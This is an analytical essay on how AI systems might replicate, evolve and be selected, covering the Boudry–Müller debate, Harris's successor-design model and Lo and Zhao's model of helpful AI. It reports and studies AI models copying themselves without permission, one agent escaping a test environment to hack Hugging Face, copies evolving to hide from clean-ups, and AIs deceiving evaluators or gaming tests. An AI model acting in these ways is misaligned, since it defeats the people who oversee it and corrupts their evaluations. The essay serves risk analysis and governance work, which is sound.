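A population of AI copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it fails or someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to make more than three attempts. At 19% it would need more than five, and at 6% about seventeen. These rates come from test machines with known types of weakness. A model would probably do worse against well-defended machines, but it might also find millions of poorly defended ones.

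A growing population of AIs doesn't necessarily evolve. If a replicator installs exactly the same weights every time, it could fill a million devices with identical systems, and selection would have no differences to act on. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at replicating. It adds that an AI that improves itself isn't necessarily replicating.

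Since computers copy files perfectly, variation would probably have to come from changes the AI made to itself. Retraining a model usually takes much more computing power than running it, so a replicator running on television boxes may be unable to alter its own weights. The easiest devices to infect may therefore be the least suitable for evolution.

Text is much easier to change than model weights. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying the files, without moving any weights. If it also edits its instructions and notes, its copies inherit the edits, including whatever it has learned about staying in operation. All three of Lewontin's conditions could then hold, and the post warns that evolution could make the problem escalate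 quickly.

But these agents rely more on outside resources. If the language model runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off access and still decides how to train the model. Selection outside human control would act on the text, while the model that interprets it would remain domesticated. An agent could escape this limit by using an open model on hardware it had taken over, but it would then face the difficulties of moving and running the model's weights.

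Selection gives the most support to the content claim if AIs begin to reproduce and vary on their own, because no human then chooses which AIs to copy. But an AI that copies itself to finish a task for its user may at first spread just as fast as one whose final goal is to replicate. Once the task is finished, the first AI has no further reason to copy itself. Selection would then favour AIs that keep copying themselves, whether because replication is their final goal, because their task never ends, or out of a habit with no goal behind it.

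The traits AIs start with would also matter. A reader of Boudry's essay remarks that feral dogs still have the traits people bred into them, and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. The first AIs to reproduce outside human control would likewise inherit most of the traits developers had trained into them. This gives some reassurance about early generations but less about later ones, because selection could remove any trait that slowed replication.

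### Why partial control can backfire

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors want AI reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects for the AIs that survive it. They compare this to the widespread use of antibiotics, which has promoted resistance.

Suppose a replicator has a million copies, and 100 of them carry a variant that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of those with the variant. After three clean-ups, about 12 copies with the variant and one ordinary copy would remain.

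| After clean-up | Ordinary copies | Copies with the variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| First | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Second | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Third | 1 | 12 or 13 | About 93% |

Regrowth between clean-ups would not change the shares if both types regrew at the same rate. Each clean-up does far more to spread the variant than ordinary differences in copying speed would, because it multiplies the variant's odds by 50, whereas the 1% advantage discussed earlier multiplied them by only 1.01 per generation.

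But resistance doesn't guarantee survival. The table also shows the total falling from a million to about a dozen. If the hidden copies double every three days, removing half of them every three days keeps their number steady, and removing half every two days drives it down. Resistance also can't evolve if all the copies are identical. People would have a much better chance of eliminating a replicator if they acted early, while it was still rare and hardly varied.

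Regulators would need a way to recognise this stage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but object that governance will be hard without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system around a model as well as what the model can do. Two obvious measures would be how many working copies each copy makes and whether copies inherit changes that affect this number.

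### Boudry and his critics on how close this is

In a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They had said that some current techniques were "edging closer" to an ecosystem, citing a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replied that people had chosen the benchmarks that determined which versions survived.

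Müller and colleagues had also argued that domestication is a poor guide to AI. People bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which have little effect on how easily an animal can be controlled, but they select AI for cognitive ability, which closes the gap in ability that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answered that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control.

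Chess programs show that ability doesn't bring a desire for power. But chess skill is useless outside chess, whereas the skills that make a good coding agent overlap with those needed to break into a computer and install a model there. Breeding AI for ability can therefore remove an obstacle to escape, even if it doesn't give the AI a motive.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million copies that each met one situation like those tested would produce about 300 failures. This estimate assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere,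 which Ofria's programs did not.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that AI may become opaque, but repeats a point he made earlier with Friederich, that people bred animals successfully without understanding heredity. This is a good answer to the claim that breeders must understand the inner workings of what they breed. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because a dog can do only limited harm in one bad moment, while a single escaped AI could start a population.

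They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry reserves the word for false signals that benefit the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in this sense without intending to, because its genes spread when predators are fooled. In his view, a deployed language model only imitates deceptive humans, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

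This last step is doubtful. Boudry himself has argued that companies retrain models that they catch deceiving people. If so, a model's propagation depends partly on what its developers notice, and a model that deceived them successfully would avoid retraining. This feedback is weaker and less direct than for the moth, but it exists even under domestication.

Boudry thinks the debate depends on two meanings of "goal": the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and serve a self that wants to survive, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. A language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. One commenter on Boudry's essay replied that agents now pursue goals for increasingly long periods. Another cited an incident in which an agent running OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If the account is accurate, an assigned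 goal was enough to take an AI outside its developers' control, although the incident involved no evolving population.

Replication can start without animal-like drives. Ray's programs had none, and Boudry observes that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone. His distinction is a good reason not to attribute a survival instinct to present models, but a much weaker reason to think they won't replicate if someone tells them to or if copying helps with a task.

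In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or permission. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He allows that a narrower principle might apply to irreversible catastrophes.

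The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry rejected the comparison because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. The authors said he had misread them and that they meant only that stricter regulation could have constrained known routes to a pandemic. Boudry's contrast is fair, but an escaped AI might not need to evolve a way to spread, as a virus does, because it could already have learned to break into computers during training.

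The practical disagreement is smaller than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and in his earlier essay he found it plausible that some AIs are "bound" to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He doesn't expect this to end the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, computer viruses and their opponents have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones that people use to hunt them down. This seems reasonable for weak replicators on household devices. It is less secure for very capable ones, since it depends on the defenders' AIs staying loyal and being at least roughly as capable.

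### A new kind of individual

Müller and colleagues warn of a "major transition" in evolution, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1990s. Typically, things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Single cells formed multicellular organisms, for example, and some insects formed colonies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight past transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

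If AI simply replaced humans, this would not be a major evolutionary transition in the sense of separate individuals joining together. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted the origin of human language, which changed how information passes from one generation to the next, and AI might qualify on similar grounds.

Something can be a major transition in evolution without being inevitable. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the past transitions could easily not have happened and that there may never be another. It also mentions another view, that evolution is bound to produce some transitions if it stays open-ended, though each particular one is a matter of chance. Even if this second view is right, the next transition need not involve AI.

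Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) describe a transition that fits the typical pattern better. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they think people and their AI systems might eventually become one "evolutionary individual", as two ancient microbes did when they merged to form the complex cell. The institute calls the idea speculative.

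In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes a scenario in which each child receives a device carrying algorithms copied from its parents' devices. The child would then inherit the partnership with AI as well as its parents' genes. If some partnerships led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the human and the AI as a pair.

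An AI that could reproduce only in this way would do best by helping its family to have children. Its generations would be as long as human ones, roughly 25 to 30 years. If it could instead copy itself to strangers' devices every few days, it could spread without helping the family, and selection on the pair would have little effect on it.

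## When AIs design their successors

People could keep control of the world's computing power and still lose influence over how AI evolves if they left the design of new systems to AI. Harris models this case mathematically: AIs design their own descendants, and humans decide how much computing power each design receives. He starts from two standard results about living things, then replaces the assumptions that don't fit AI.

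### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If *z* is the amount of the trait that an individual has, *f* is its fitness and *f̄* is the population's mean fitness, then

change in mean *z* = Cov(*f*, *z*) / *f̄* + average of (*z*′ − *z*).

Here *z*′ is the mean trait among an individual's offspring, and the average weights each parent by its number of offspring. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The other term measures imperfect inheritance and is negative if offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents.

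Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows as a special case. Let the trait be fitness itself, and assume that offspring are exactly as fit as their parents. The inheritance term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

change in mean fitness = Var(*f*) / *f̄*.

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall.

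If 100 programs leave one copy each and another 100 leave two, mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The theorem predicts that the mean will rise by 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17, to 1.67. Counting gives the same answer, since the next generation has 100 programs with a fitness of 1 and 200 with a fitness of 2. The mean then climbs to 1.8, 1.89 and so on towards 2. It never passes 2, because selection can only spread variants that already exist.

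All this depends on faithful inheritance. If offspring in this example were on average 0.3 less fit than their parents, mean fitness would fall from 1.5 to about 1.37, even though the fitter programs left twice as many copies.

### Survival of the flattest

With enough mutation, the fittest type can lose to a less fit one. Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape where each location is a different combination of traits. A type at the top of a tall, narrow peak has many offspring, but most mutate into something much less fit. A type on a lower, broader peak has fewer offspring, but most are nearly as fit as their parent.

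For peaks with the shape of a bell curve, Harris derives the factor λ by which the population on a peak eventually grows each generation:

λ = *f*ₘₐₓ × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(*d*/2),

where *f*ₘₐₓ is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of traits that mutate, and ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width.

With two traits, a peak with a height of 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation has ν = 1 and λ = 2 × 0.382, or about 0.76, so a population on it shrinks. A peak with a height of 1.5 that is ten times as wide has ν = 0.01 and λ = 1.5 × 0.905, or about 1.36. The population on the broad peak wins, even though the best type on the narrow peak has a third more offspring. Experiments with viruses have confirmed that this can happen.

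### A tree of designs

DNA mutations are random and mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them. An AI that designs its successor might deliberately change almost everything at once. Harris agrees with Boudry and Friederich that such differences are radical, but accounts for them mathematically.

He treats the number of possible programs as infinite because it is so large. The number of possible programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or get stuck in a loop. He arranges the programs in a branching tree, where each program has a fixed probability of proposing each of its possible successors. No branch leads back to an earlier program, so the population can't settle into a steady balance between selection and mutation, as a population of organisms can.

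Humans set each program's fitness, meaning the computing power that its descendants receive. They might base this on how well the program does its other work, or on their judgement after talking to it and testing the successors it proposes. They don't choose what it proposes, which depends only on its code and the computer that runs it. Harris deliberately attributes no intentions to the programs, so his theorems are only about which programs become common.

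Fitness doesn't have to rise in such a tree. In the simplest case, every program proposes exactly one successor, and their fitnesses are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Only one type exists at any time, so selection has no variation to act on, and mean fitness falls towards zero. An AI could design a successor worse than itself by mistake, or because a worse design is a necessary step towards a much better one.

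### Programs with successful descendants

A program's descendants may be nothing like it, so its own fitness is a poor predictor of how its lineage will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 1.1. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing. B's lineage overtakes it after 13 generations and is about 36 times as large after 50.

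Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a lineage grows each generation. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of the lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

*g* = the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows.

A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.1. The exponent is the geometric mean of a lineage's fitness across generations, because growth multiplies. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 outgrows it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

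A lineage takes over if its long-run growth rate is higher than that of the rest of the population, because the ratio between their sizes then grows exponentially and the lineage's share approaches 100%. Some lineages fluctuate too much to have a single long-run growth rate. In that case, a lineage is certain to take over if its slowest long-run rate is higher than the fastest long-run rate of the rest of the population. If only its fastest rate is higher than their fastest, it will repeatedly come close to taking over, but its rivals may keep recovering.

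A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the ancestor's lineage includes all of the program's descendants. Bad design choices can therefore have permanent effects. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The change in fitness is 1/2 in the first generation and halves in each generation after that. The line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2. A line that gets worse at the first step can never exceed 1, even if every later step is an improvement, and its share of the population shrinks toward zero.

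Selection here favours programs that design good successors, or successors that will themselves design good ones. The takeover criterion doesn't favour evolutionary goals over obedience in this process. An AI whose final goal was its own lineage's success would have a strong reason to design successors well, but an equally skilled AI that did so because its developers asked would have the same exponent.

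However, AIs that design their successors could make goals much more heritable than they are now. An agent that judges every change by its present goal, which Everitt and colleagues call "realistic", would try to give its successors the same goal. Selection could then act on goals directly, and which goals spread would depend on what humans rewarded.

### Keeping copies that never change

If designs kept getting worse, developers would naturally go back to an earlier version. Harris formalises this as "η-locking", which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any reachable design can have.

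The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Let the highest reachable fitness be 2 and the chance of locking be 10%, and call a program "high" if its fitness is above 1.9. The locked high programs eventually multiply by more than 1.9 per generation, and all their descendants are locked high programs too. The rest of the population can't keep up:

- Locked programs that aren't high multiply by at most 1.9.
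- Unlocked programs that aren't high also multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked high programs multiply by up to 2, but at least 10% of their offspring are locked high programs, so the offspring that remain in this part of the population number at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per parent.

The takeover criterion implies that the share of locked high programs approaches 100%. The same argument works if "high" means above any number less than 2, such as 1.99, so fitness concentrates at its upper limit of 2.

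The theorem doesn't give a timescale for this. If the number of locked high programs grew by a factor of 1.95 per generation and the number of other programs by a factor of 1.9, the ratio of locked high programs to the rest would take about 266 generations to grow a thousandfold.

The guarantee is much weaker if each program has only a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness then can't fall below 10% of the maximum, or 0.2 in this example, but mean fitness might still go up and down forever.

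The upper limit on fitness matters too. Without one, a new design might be so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring outnumber all the older locked copies. If most of those offspring have zero fitness, so does most of the population, and this can happen again in the next generation. With a 10% chance of locking, almost 90% of programs could have zero fitness at any given time, even while mean fitness grew without limit.

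Locking is plausible because developers can store a model's weights and run it again years later. A stored model keeps its abilities, but its fitness would change with the work people wanted done, just as Spiegelman's resistant RNA had an advantage only while the inhibiting chemical was present. Harris assumes each program's fitness never changes, so his result applies best where people use the same criteria for a very long time.

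When fitness has an upper limit, the share of locked programs approaches 100%, so eventually almost no program in use will ever redesign itself. If the programs have goals, this would be a form of value lock-in.

### Does higher fitness serve human interests?

Humans want useful AI, but they can only reward what they can measure. Harris therefore allows programs of equal fitness to differ in their value to humans, and writes μ(*f*) for the average value of programs with fitness *f*. He assumes that the population's value is the sum of what each program contributes. If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and μ is continuous with no infinite losses, then the population's expected value approaches μ(*f*\*), where *f*\* is the highest reachable fitness.

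This is good news only if the fittest programs are good for people. If they do harm on average, μ(*f*\*) is negative, and selection reliably leads to a harmful population.

Rare catastrophes can make the expected value of a program negative even when the fittest programs are useful. Suppose an ordinary program has a value of 1 and a catastrophic one has a value of −1 billion. If one program in a million is catastrophic, the expected value is about −999. As catastrophic programs become rarer, the expected value approaches 1, because the damage each can do is limited. But if their share halves each generation while the damage each can do doubles, the expected loss never shrinks. In Harris's most extreme example, a program's value is the logarithm of its fitness, so a single program with zero fitness counts as an infinite loss.

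Even the favourable theorem is about the long run, and it values each generation separately. Under the theorem, a disaster in the fifth generation does not affect the value of the sixth, although a real disaster might leave nobody to benefit from the sixth.

### Selection for deception

Human evaluators can be fooled, so Harris also considers an AI whose fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive its evaluators. He assumes the two traits evolve independently, which means a deceptive AI is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts of fitness rise to their maximum.

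If capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1, only a program with the most of both can reach the maximum of 11. A fully capable honest AI has a fitness of 10, so its deceptive counterpart has a 10% advantage. As calculated earlier, a variant with that advantage grows from one in 1,000 to half the population in about 72 generations.

The result would be the same if deception multiplied the rewards of capability instead of adding to them, as long as it always helped. That last assumption is more doubtful, because evaluators sometimes catch deceptive AIs and can penalise them. If a successful deception adds 1 to an AI's score and a detected one subtracts 10, deception raises the average score only when evaluators catch fewer than one attempt in 11, or about 9%. If they catch more than that, selection works against deception, but it still favours any form that they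 catch less often, much as Ofria's test favoured programs that hid their copying speed.

### Would objective criteria help?

Harris provisionally suggests that people should allocate computing power to AIs based on their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of on human judgement. An AI would then gain nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. He accepts that AIs might still exploit flaws in the tasks (reward hacking), so his proposal addresses only deception aimed at people.

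This limitation seems serious. Ofria's test of copying speed was objective, yet programs still evolved to behave differently while it was measuring them. Coding tests are objective too, but an agent that spots two faulty tests and writes code to pass them will outscore one that writes correct code. An AI can still fool an automatic evaluator, and may do so more easily than it could fool a human, because an automatic evaluator can't become suspicious.

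Objective criteria also leave out much of what people want from an AI, such as honesty or good judgement in an unfamiliar situation. If AIs earned computing power only through benchmark scores, selection would stop rewarding both the appearance of these qualities and the qualities themselves. Good benchmarks may also become scarcer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

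The remedy seems more useful for some parts of the job than for others. When a computer can check an answer completely, as with a formal proof, there is little reason to let an AI's persuasiveness affect the result. For the rest, people need ways to detect deception often enough that an AI would not benefit from attempting it.

Harris says his model is extremely simplified. The AIs in it don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or respond to what humans do, and humans don't respond to them. The AIs also can't change how they design successors after seeing which designs succeed. The lack of strategy is probably the most important omission. In the model, a deceptive design has to appear and then spread over many generations, but an AI that understood how people allocate computing power could deliberately design a deceptive successor in a single step.

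Harris also takes for granted that humans control computing power throughout, whereas Lo and Zhao model how humans and AI affect each other's growth.

### How much of AI does AI design now?

AI does a large and growing share of the work of building AI, but people still direct most of it. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some experts see this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software.

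Some of the confusion comes from the term "recursive self-improvement." It usually refers to AI that helps build a better AI, which then helps build an even better one. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only for AI that does the work fully on its own. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale proposed by Chinese researchers, in which humans still lead most of the development at the lower levels.

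In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated from end to end. AI was automating parts of the work, but humans remained involved. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives Google DeepMind's internal figures up to September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to add changes to the code were "fully autonomous", meaning the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, repeatedly corrected the AI or rewrote important parts themselves.

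These percentages count a routine fix and a new training method equally, so they don't show who had the important ideas. Even a "fully autonomous" change could begin with a person deciding what to change.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may still be consistent with the October report, because the article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which could improve the models without yet speeding up the whole process by much.

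Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune, "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Google and Anthropic measure different things, so their figures don't show which company has automated more.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed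 around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that share.

If the estimate of a doubling is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the team, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so doubling the total would require better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she estimates that labour is currently sped up by perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate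 about twelve.

Cotra warns that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Huxiu expects progress to slow, because training a large model takes months, new data centres take years, improvements get harder to find, and open-ended research has no automatic way to check results. These constraints are real, but Cotra's calculation already allows for limited computing power and harder discoveries. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

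Faster research would shorten the generations in Harris's model. The 72 generations that a deceptive variant needs to reach half the population would take 18 years at one generation every three months, but less than a year and a half at one a week.

A model that speeds up work on its successor also helps its lineage in the way the lineage exponent measures. If two companies have equally good models today, the one whose model is better at AI research will probably have the better model next year. Competition between developers may therefore already favour AI that is good at designing AI, even though people still make many design decisions.

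In Harris's model, people make none of those decisions and only choose between finished designs. If Boudry and Friederich are right that choosing which variants to keep matters most, people could hand over much of the design work and still steer the result. But they would depend more on their ability to judge designs they didn't make and may not understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration, something the usual capability tests may not show.

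## Does dependence on humans favour AI that helps them?

An AI that no longer needs people to copy it might still need their help if a power failure, chip shortage or newly discovered security flaw put every copy out of action at once. Butler expected that machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao examine this idea with a mathematical model in which the human and AI populations affect each other's growth rates. They find that selection favours helpful AI only if people give more help to the AIs that have helped them, so dependence alone isn't enough.

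The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In each generation, a self-directed instance uses all its resources to make more instances, while an aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. An instance counts as aligned because of this behaviour, whatever its goals. Instances in a lineage inherit the same probability of taking the aligned action, and each one chooses independently.

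In an ordinary generation, self-directed instances leave more successors than aligned ones, because helping humans uses resources. Occasionally a shock hits the whole lineage, and an instance then leaves successors only if it is restored. People restore aligned instances more often than self-directed ones, but the lineage may also be able to restore some instances itself.

If people restored all instances equally often, helping people would give a lineage no advantage over its competitors. A lineage that made people healthier or richer might enable them to support more AI, but competing lineages would get the same support without spending resources on helping.

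### Insurance against shared failures

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, explain why a lineage might do best by mixing two kinds of behaviour. They imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny generations, which are 75% of all generations, each valley nest produces three offspring and each plateau nest produces none. In rainy generations, the results are reversed.

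An individual animal has the best chance if it always nests in the valley. In a simulation, the type that always nested there grew from 10 animals to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, then died out in the first rain. The type that chose the valley 75% of the time had only about 31,000 members by then, but reached 174 million by generation 25.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) defines a bet-hedging strategy as one that raises the geometric mean of a lineage's fitness while lowering the ordinary average. Because growth multiplies across generations, one generation with near-zero fitness can undo many good ones. The classic example, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, is a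 desert plant that spreads the germination of its seeds over several years.

Helping humans can protect an AI lineage in the same way. Suppose that helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, that people restore every aligned instance and no others, and that a shock occurs in one generation out of 50. The table shows how large a lineage would be after 50 such generations, as a percentage of its size if helping used no resources and people restored every instance.

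| Share of instances that help | Relative size after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

The shock wipes out a lineage that never helps, while one that always helps survives intact but reproduces 10% less in each of the 49 ordinary generations. A lineage in which 20% of instances help ends up about 13 times as large as one in which all of them do.

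### How much help selection favours

If people restore AIs after shocks but don't reward them at other times, the share of aligned behaviour at which a lineage grows fastest in the long run is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/(2*s* − 1).

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The symbols mean the following:

- *p* is the probability that a generation brings a shock.
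- *c* is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so 0.5 means that they don't discriminate and 1 means that they never make a mistake. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5.
- *h*ₕ is the number of successors that human restoration gives an instance after a shock.
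- *h*ₐ is the number it would leave without any human help.

Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It comes from the simplest case, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. In that case, a shock multiplies the lineage by an amount proportional to *f*, the share that helps, and an ordinary generation multiplies it by an amount proportional to 1 − *cf*. The average logarithm of growth is then *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*), plus a constant. It peaks where *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. The hedge is therefore larger when shocks are more common and smaller when helping reduces ordinary growth more.

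The second term, leakage, accounts for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, which benefit from the insurance without giving anything in return. The third, substitution, accounts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.1 and no self-restoration, the hedge is 20%, and the result depends heavily on accuracy:

| Targeting accuracy | Leakage | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
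|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 5.4% | About 15% |
| 90% | 12.3% | About 8% |
| 85.5% or less | 20% or more | 0 |

Self-restoration has a similar effect. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours giving humans no help once a lineage's own restoration capacity exceeds about 20% of what humans provide. At 90% accuracy, this threshold falls to about 6%.

Even in the best case here, 80% of the lineage's behaviour is self-directed. Hedging mixes this behaviour with helping humans, so it can't make AI reliably helpful. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds in a related model that selection eliminates an action completely only in situations where the environment never rewards it.

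### Rewards in ordinary times

People can do much better by also rewarding helpful AIs when nothing has gone wrong. Let *B* be the reward, as a fraction of the successors a self-directed instance normally leaves. If people reward aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, an aligned instance gains (2*s* − 1)*B* more on average. Writing *r* for 2*s* − 1, selection favours full alignment whenever

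*rB* ≥ *c*.

This looks like Hamilton's rule, which Hendrycks used to argue that selection wouldn't favour helping humans, because AIs aren't related to humans. But in Lo and Zhao's version, *r* measures how reliably people favour those who help them, so kinship isn't needed.

Smaller rewards also matter, because they reduce the net cost of the insurance. The hedge term becomes *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*), which rises steeply as the reward approaches the cost. With 90% accuracy and the same shock probability and cost as before, the favoured share changes as follows:

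| Reward | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | About 8% |
| 5% | About 21% |
| 10% | About 89% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

AI development is currently closer to this case than to the one without rewards, since people give more computing power to models they find useful. But buyers may also reward agents that harm other people, such as the less cautious agent in the two-agent market. If people reward such agents about as often as agents that benefit people in general, *r* is close to zero and even a large *B* has little effect.

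### How the arrangement can undo itself

A lineage can insure itself by building its own backup systems instead of helping people. With 90% accuracy and 10% of its resources spent on helping, each unit spent brings extra restoration equal to *r*/*c* = 8 times *h*ₕ. If a unit spent on backups brings more than that, selection favours spending nothing on people. The change is abrupt because, in Lo and Zhao's model, the better form of insurance completely replaces the other. Better backup technology could therefore have little visible effect on AI behaviour for a long time and then end the helping altogether.

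AI can also outgrow the help available. Suppose a lineage's capacity to restore itself is 5% of the human help each instance receives, and people can provide only a fixed total. If the AI population grows fivefold, each instance receives a fifth as much help, so the same capacity is now 25% of that help. This is above the 20% limit, although the technology hasn't changed. The loss of alignment becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks keep cutting the population back, and alignment may return.

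This dilution applies to help that people have to ration, such as hardware or repair work, but not to a software patch, which can serve any number of instances.

People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and the benefits of better AI behaviour can reach those who never check. In the example with a 2% chance of a shock, people's average accuracy must exceed 85.5% before selection favours any help from AI. If some people target perfectly and the rest choose at random, more than 71% must be in the first group. When the benefits are equally available to all, people who check do worse than those who don't, and become fewer. Checking can sustain itself if it brings enough private benefit, but only once enough people already do it.

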